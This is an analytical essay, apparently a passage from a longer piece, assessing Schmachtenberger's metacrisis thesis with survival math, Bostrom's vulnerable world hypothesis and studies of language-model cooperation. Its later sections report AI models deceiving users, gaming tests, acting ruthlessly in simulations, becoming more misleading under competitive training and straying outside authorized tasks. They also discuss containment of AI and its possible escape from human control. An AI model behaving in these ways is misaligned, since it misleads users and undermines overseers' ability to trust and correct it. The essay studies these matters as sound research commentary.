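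Schmachtenberger's historical argument is weaker. He told Hagens that environmental destruction has been ending civilizations for thousands of years, and that only the scale is new. The popular example is Easter Island, whose people supposedly cut down their trees and then starved. In 2024 geneticists studied the ancient genomes of 15 islanders and found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. The documented disaster came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru took many islanders and disease killed many more.

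Other collapses had many causes. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in 1988 that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and canals until each addition uses more resources than it brings in. He described collapse as a rapid return to a simpler society, which may leave some ordinary people better off. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found in 2023 that the risk of a state ending rose for about two centuries and then leveled off. This suggests that states become fragile as they age, but it doesn't show that they all end because of the same flaw. Peoples also usually survive these collapses. For example, millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

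A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum saw a contradiction in arguments from past collapses. If civilizations collapsed regardless of their culture, changing ours won't save it, but if culture decides the outcome, we can learn little about our own future from the collapse of very different cultures. Schmachtenberger could reply that those cultures differed in many ways but all rewarded narrow goals. He would then need to show that societies with more restraint lasted longer.

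Schmachtenberger's point that a worldwide civilization has no neighbors to carry on after it is stronger, although worldwide trade also lets a region whose harvest fails buy food from the other side of the planet.

### One cause or many?

Schmachtenberger says that anyone who deals with some of the risks but not their shared cause will "only buy a tiny bit of time", because he expects another disaster to replace any that people prevent. Blocking one harm can also move it elsewhere. In *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, NonZeroSumJames recalls Schmachtenberger's example of a region that stopped elephant poaching, after which the poachers turned to more endangered animals.

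Some readers on the effective altruism forum doubt that these dangers share a cause. One agreed that technology has increased people's power to destroy themselves, but rejected the claim that our culture is too immature to handle it. The reader wrote that "culture" covers values, symbols, assumptions and much else, and that countries have often cooperated when it mattered, as they did on chemical weapons. Another accepted that dangers can make each other worse, but said this doesn't mean they have a root cause that anyone can address. One writer, whose dialogue had started one of these discussions, replied that such critics rely on modern habits of thought, which work for building bridges but may not work for a fast-changing world. This warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the dangers share a cause.

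The ozone treaty offers a partial test of Schmachtenberger's argument. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Solving one problem worsened another, as he would expect. But in 2016 the treaty's members used it to address the new problem too, agreeing to a phase-down of HFCs that could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

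How long a single fix delays catastrophe also depends on how the risk is distributed among the dangers. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, which makes the average wait 100 years. If ten dangers contribute equally, removing one cuts the risk to 0.9% and extends the wait to only 111 years. If one danger makes up 80% of the total, removing it extends the wait to 500 years. One forum commenter complained that talk of a metacrisis treats all threats as roughly equal when they increasingly don't seem to be.

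Commenters also asked what anyone could do about a root cause. One described a catch-22 in which people need healthy institutions to repair broken ones. Another wanted problems paired with clear solutions, such as approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. A defender of the metacrisis view suggested finding ways to build trust on a large scale, since a lack of it holds back work on every other problem. Low trust is at least a specific candidate for a shared cause, but until someone knows how to remove such a cause, it makes sense to keep working on the largest risks one by one.

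### What "self-terminating" requires

Schmachtenberger's conclusion is also about how risk accumulates over time. If civilization faces a constant 0.2% risk of ending each year, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. Over longer periods, the chance approaches zero.

If the risk falls fast enough, the result is different. When the yearly risk at time *t* is *h(t)*, the chance of surviving to time *T* is

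S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, it adds up to 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72, over endless time. Civilization's chance of lasting forever is then exp(−0.72), or about 49%, although it starts with five times the risk of the first case.

A falling risk is not always enough for civilization to survive. In the last row of the table, the risk also starts at 1%, but it takes 100 years to halve, another 200 to halve again, and another 400 to halve a third time.

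| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.2% | 13.5% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 49% | 49% |
| Starts at 1%, falls as 1/(100 + t) | 9% | 0 |

To show that civilization is certain to end, Schmachtenberger would therefore have to show that risk won't fall fast enough, which his critics dispute. He would also need a timescale, because eventual certainty alone isn't what people mean by self-termination. A constant one-in-a-million yearly risk from asteroids would also eventually end any civilization, but it would take almost 700,000 years to reach a 50% chance of doing so.

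Schmachtenberger expects the risk to stay high mainly because people can't uninvent powerful technology. "Exponential tech cant be put back in the bag," he writes on Civilization Emerging. The record since 1945 is mixed, with fewer nuclear warheads than at the peak but more countries that have them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) quotes a more hopeful John von Neumann, the mathematician, who wrote in 1955 that humanity "seems to have a congenital ability to come through" such tests. But only survivors can look back on their record, so past survival is weaker evidence than it appears. One forum commenter gave a 75% chance that civilizations like ours are not inherently self-terminating, but nobody has good enough data to settle the number.

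### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more exact version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition".

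Under that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that some would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Schmachtenberger gives no comparable threshold for "self-terminate".

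Some of Bostrom's cases are multipolar traps, such as a much worse form of global warming in which everyone gains a little by adding to the damage. Others don't require competition. For example, if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, one murderous person in a million would be enough to destroy cities everywhere. Neither agreements between governments nor wisdom in almost everyone else would prevent this. Bostrom considers intensive surveillance and strong global government as ways out. He acknowledges that they bring serious dangers, and Schmachtenberger thinks they would be tyranny.

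Nielsen asks a similar question about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects people to find some eventually if today's institutions continue, but argues that the danger depends on a society's defenses as well as on the laws of nature. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. People could therefore lower the risk by developing defenses before the weapons they counter, without first redesigning civilization. A few inventions may have no possible defense, and the only protection against those would be to stop the research that leads to them.

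## How AI is said to speed this up, and the way out he proposes

Schmachtenberger expects AI to reduce the time people have to develop defenses before weapons. In his 2023 conversation with Hagens, he claimed that AI accelerates every other danger because it helps anyone pursue any goal. He also claimed that a general AI with goals of its own would be a new danger, and only this second claim requires a machine to escape human control.

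### An accelerant and a risk

Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help its owner design a virus or a better drone. It can also help design better chips for the next AI. The military calls a technology "dual use" if it has both civilian and military uses, and Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use". A company that builds a tool for a good purpose also makes harmful uses easier. In the organism.earth transcript, he says that software for finding cancer drugs can also help people design biological weapons, and that a terrorist can use a program for running supply chains to find where to break them.

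He adds that the market favors developers who worry least. A company that studies the risks thoroughly launches later, while its less careful rival gains customers and can spend the revenue on lobbying.

AI also helps defenders, for instance by speeding up vaccine research. Schmachtenberger accepts that AI could help cure cancers and improve clean energy, and he doesn't estimate whether attackers or defenders will gain more. He is pessimistic because of how he sees present incentives, and he says people would use AI for different things if civilization had better goals. Anyone who rejects his argument about competition can therefore accept that AI is an accelerant without expecting a catastrophe.

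The danger from general AI depends less on that argument. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and money, so a machine that sets its own intermediate goals would probably seek both. Even a wise civilization could mistakenly build such a machine that was far more capable than people and didn't share their aims, and it might treat them as people have treated other species.

Wilberg (2025), in the slides *Metacrisis and AI governance*, notes that specialists already knew about races between developers and about AI's effect on other risks. He finds more novelty in the idea that civilization itself is misaligned, meaning it doesn't serve what people really value. If so, making an AI obey current institutions would not be enough.

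### The rebound effect

Hagens worries that AI will speed up the economy's use of energy and materials. On The Great Simplification, he compared it to pressing the "turbo button" in a video game. He expects AI's own use of electricity and water to matter less than the other consumption it accelerates.

Schmachtenberger's example is mining. Suppose a company mines 100 tons of ore with 100 units of energy, and AI cuts the energy needed per ton by 20%. If the company still mined 100 tons, it would save 20 units. But lower costs make poorer deposits profitable, so it mines more. If output rises to 110 tons, it uses 88 units and saves only 12. The extra mining has used up 40% of the expected saving, which is called a 40% rebound. If output rises to 130 tons, it uses 104 units, more than before. A rebound of over 100% is called the Jevons paradox.

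As evidence, Hagens said that since 1990 energy efficiency has risen by 36% and energy use by 63%. Both figures fit the period up to 2018. He put the gain in efficiency at about 1.1% a year, which compounds to 36% over those 28 years. International Energy Agency statistics show world energy supply growing by 63% in that time, from about 8.8 to 14.3 billion tonnes of oil equivalent.

Hagens's two figures alone don't show that greater efficiency caused energy use to rise, however. The world's population grew by about 44% over the same period, so energy use per person rose by only about 13%. If output had grown as much without any gain in efficiency, energy use would have risen by about 122% (1.36 × 1.63 ≈ 2.22). This comparison doesn't refute Hagens, because he thinks greater efficiency is part of the reason output grew.

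Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that the rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings across an economy. In 2022 Anne Berner and colleagues estimated a rebound of 78% to 101% within two years in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. These estimates support Hagens's doubt that efficiency alone will save much energy, but mostly fall short of a true Jevons paradox. They also predate the wide use of AI.

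A binding cap on emissions would stop the rebound effect from adding carbon, however cheap energy became. Hagens himself expects efficiency to be very useful once the economy stops growing. The rebound effect is therefore a good argument for limits, which governments could impose without replacing the market.

### Who can safely build general AI

Schmachtenberger's strongest claim about AI, at about two hours and 53 minutes, is that "you cannot safely build increasingly general intelligences" under capitalism and competition between states. He argues that companies will build AI for profit and states will build it to gain an advantage over other states, and that a powerful enough optimizer will sacrifice whatever those aims leave out. He says builders could "possibly" do it safely only if their own goal were the thriving of all life, forever.

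No existing company or government meets this standard, so the claim implies that nobody should build general AI yet. It assumes that an AI inherits its makers' narrow goals. But a company that wants profit has to train its model toward a more specific goal, such as passing tests or pleasing users, and the model may learn yet another goal.

Affonso (2026) offers some evidence about this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

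Developers therefore do influence how their models behave, as Schmachtenberger would expect. But models from developers competing in the same industry still behaved very differently. Over several generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Developers evidently have a lot of room to choose how they train models, even with a profit motive, though cooperating in a game falls far short of caring for all life.

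Flawed institutions can also build safe things if outsiders constrain them. Aircraft manufacturers seek profit, but regulators, lawsuits and nervous passengers make crashes expensive for them. Schmachtenberger could reply that investigators learn from each crash, whereas a catastrophe caused by general AI might leave nobody to learn from it.

David Dalrymple, who until recently directed the £59 million British research program Safeguarded AI, has worked on a method that requires neither a trustworthy AI nor wise owners. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. Engineers would keep the AI in a sealed system and ask it for, say, the design of a face mask. The request would include some 50 tiebreakers so that only one design could be correct, and the AI would have to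 prove that it had found that design. It would then be unable to hide anything harmful in the answer.

Dalrymple estimates that such tasks could make up 5% to 12% of GDP. He no longer expects governments to agree to use AI only in this way, partly because China is trying to develop its own advanced chipmaking machines. His method suggests that narrow institutions could use powerful AI safely, but his pessimism about governments supports Schmachtenberger's warning that competition will prevent this.

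### Dalrymple's case for wiser machines

Dalrymple is nevertheless optimistic, because he now expects capable AI to lean toward shared moral notions. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022.

He used to think that a system could easily gain ability without moral sense. AlphaGo Zero had persuaded him, because it mastered Go without studying human games. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing. In January 2026, Alfour and davidad (Dalrymple's online name) debated the implications in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* Dalrymple argued that the most efficient way to gain broad ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and make them more coherent.

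He also cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models also began praising Hitler. He infers that good and evil lie along a single direction inside a model, so training on one kind of behavior shifts its whole character. He reasons that rewarding a model for honesty therefore makes it better in general, while rewarding it only for passing tests encourages deception, which he thinks happened with OpenAI's o3. But he expects the market to correct this, because customers don't want deceptive products.

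Much of Dalrymple's evidence comes from his own conversations with models. He calls it "radically empirical" and warns that he can't pass it on to anyone else. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, replied that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask, and that long conversations with them distort a person's judgment. Dalrymple conceded that models still often try to deceive their users. In the episode's introduction, the AI model Fable 5 writes that a model might give wise-sounding answers because it understands goodness or because it has learned what wise-sounding people approve of.

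Claude models acted ruthlessly in business simulations by the company Andon Labs, which also fits poorly with Dalrymple's view. He blames a training method that taught them to treat tests as games. He may be right, but Schmachtenberger would expect good behavior to fail under competition for profit.

### Experiments on competition and cooperation

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for approval. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts based on real source material. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between pairs of messages. They then trained each writing model on the winning messages and the audience's comments. The table shows how much more often the trained version won against the original, and how often its messages were misleading.

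| Model and task | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but harm still rose in nine out of ten cases across all the measures, which also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. This fits Schmachtenberger's argument that optimizing one metric damages things that metric leaves out.

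The effects were mostly small, however. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Its headline result for elections takes the gain in votes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. The simulated buyers couldn't return a product, sue or warn their friends, and Dalrymple's hopes for the market depend on such reactions.

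In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether better reasoning makes models more selfish. They had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game about shared resources. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, each token given produced 1.6 for the group but returned only about 0.23 to the giver. Players could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another.

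Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

This doesn't show that smarter systems are always more selfish. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens when set to reason briefly and 12.6 when set to reason at length, though the second figure comes from a single run. Newer reasoning models also cooperate more with some partners than others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged 91.2 on a measure of cooperation with generous partners and 17.7 with exploitative ones.

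Researchers have also looked for motives in the models' written reasoning. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, and their private notes suggested they did so on purpose. Such notes are uncertain evidence of motive, since *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found changes in behavior that hardly appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning.

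All these experiments show how particular models respond to rules that researchers chose, but civilizations can change their own rules, and their members live with the results for generations. The experiments make parts of Schmachtenberger's mechanism more believable, but they can't show that it ends in collapse.

### OpenAI holds back a model

Schmachtenberger cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that good intentions give way to competition. People worried about safety founded both companies, which then joined the AI race. A recent decision at OpenAI allows a small test of whether companies that show restraint lose to those that don't.

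Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

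OpenAI, a leading company, therefore held back a model and stayed in the race, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that whoever abstains loses. But it had released another model by November. Restraint may also have suited its commercial interests, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be whether a company would give up, for years, a profitable model that served its customers well but harmed everyone else.

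### The third attractor

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into. Schmachtenberger sees two bad attractors ahead. If markets keep running the world, he argues, AI will help companies profit at everyone else's expense, leading to catastrophe. A central AI system might instead track all the hidden harms and plan around them, but whoever controlled it would face no checks on their power, and he expects tyranny.

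He therefore wants a "third attractor", a new form of collective decision-making that can coordinate the whole world without giving anyone total control. He compares AI's role in it to that of the printing press in early democracy. He says people designing a democracy today would consider voting from home, secure digital identities and ways to verify where information came from. AI might also help large populations keep some of the trust and care found in small groups. He means limited tools, not a general AI that governs.

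Wilberg mentions Taiwan's digital democracy as one source of ideas. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to look for common ground on regulating Uber. The discussion helped shape the rules that followed. The experiment was encouraging, but a dispute about taxis within one country is far easier to settle than an arms race.

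The choice may also be less stark than Schmachtenberger suggests. Governments already restrain markets without controlling everything, and the ozone treaty dealt with a global danger without a world government. He could answer that AI is harder to monitor than refrigerator chemicals and offers a much greater military advantage, but he would still need to show that improving existing institutions wouldn't be enough.

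Hagens objected that a group developing AI in the service of all life would still lose to armies and giant corporations. Schmachtenberger conceded that "it doesn't look good", but he hoped that enough people would see that the race endangers them too and agree to slow down. Earlier he had told Hagens that "agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap".

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers tested six models on four dilemmas, and all of them betrayed their partners in one-off games. (Affonso's games ran for several rounds, which gives players a reason to cooperate.) The researchers then added arrangements such as binding contracts. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two betrayers get 1 each. If only one player betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If a contract transfers 2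 points from the betrayer to the victim, betrayal earns 1 and cooperation earns 2, whatever the other player does.

Contracts and trusted mediators worked best. When the researchers simulated selection for the highest scores, cooperation under these arrangements became more common. Competition can therefore favor cooperators under the right rules, contrary to Hagens's fear. But the game enforced its contracts automatically, and Schmachtenberger doesn't explain who would enforce an agreement between rival states. He also doesn't specify what AI developers would have to stop doing, how inspectors would detect cheating or what would happen to cheaters. He leaves open whether to help wise people gain power or to help those who already have it become wiser.

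Dalrymple thinks countries would easily agree to stop if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but they don't. He considers a narrower deal feasible, in which the United States and China would offer their most capable models only to vetted organizations. Both could accept this because neither would have to stop competing. It would make AI less useful to criminals and terrorists, but the race between states would continue.
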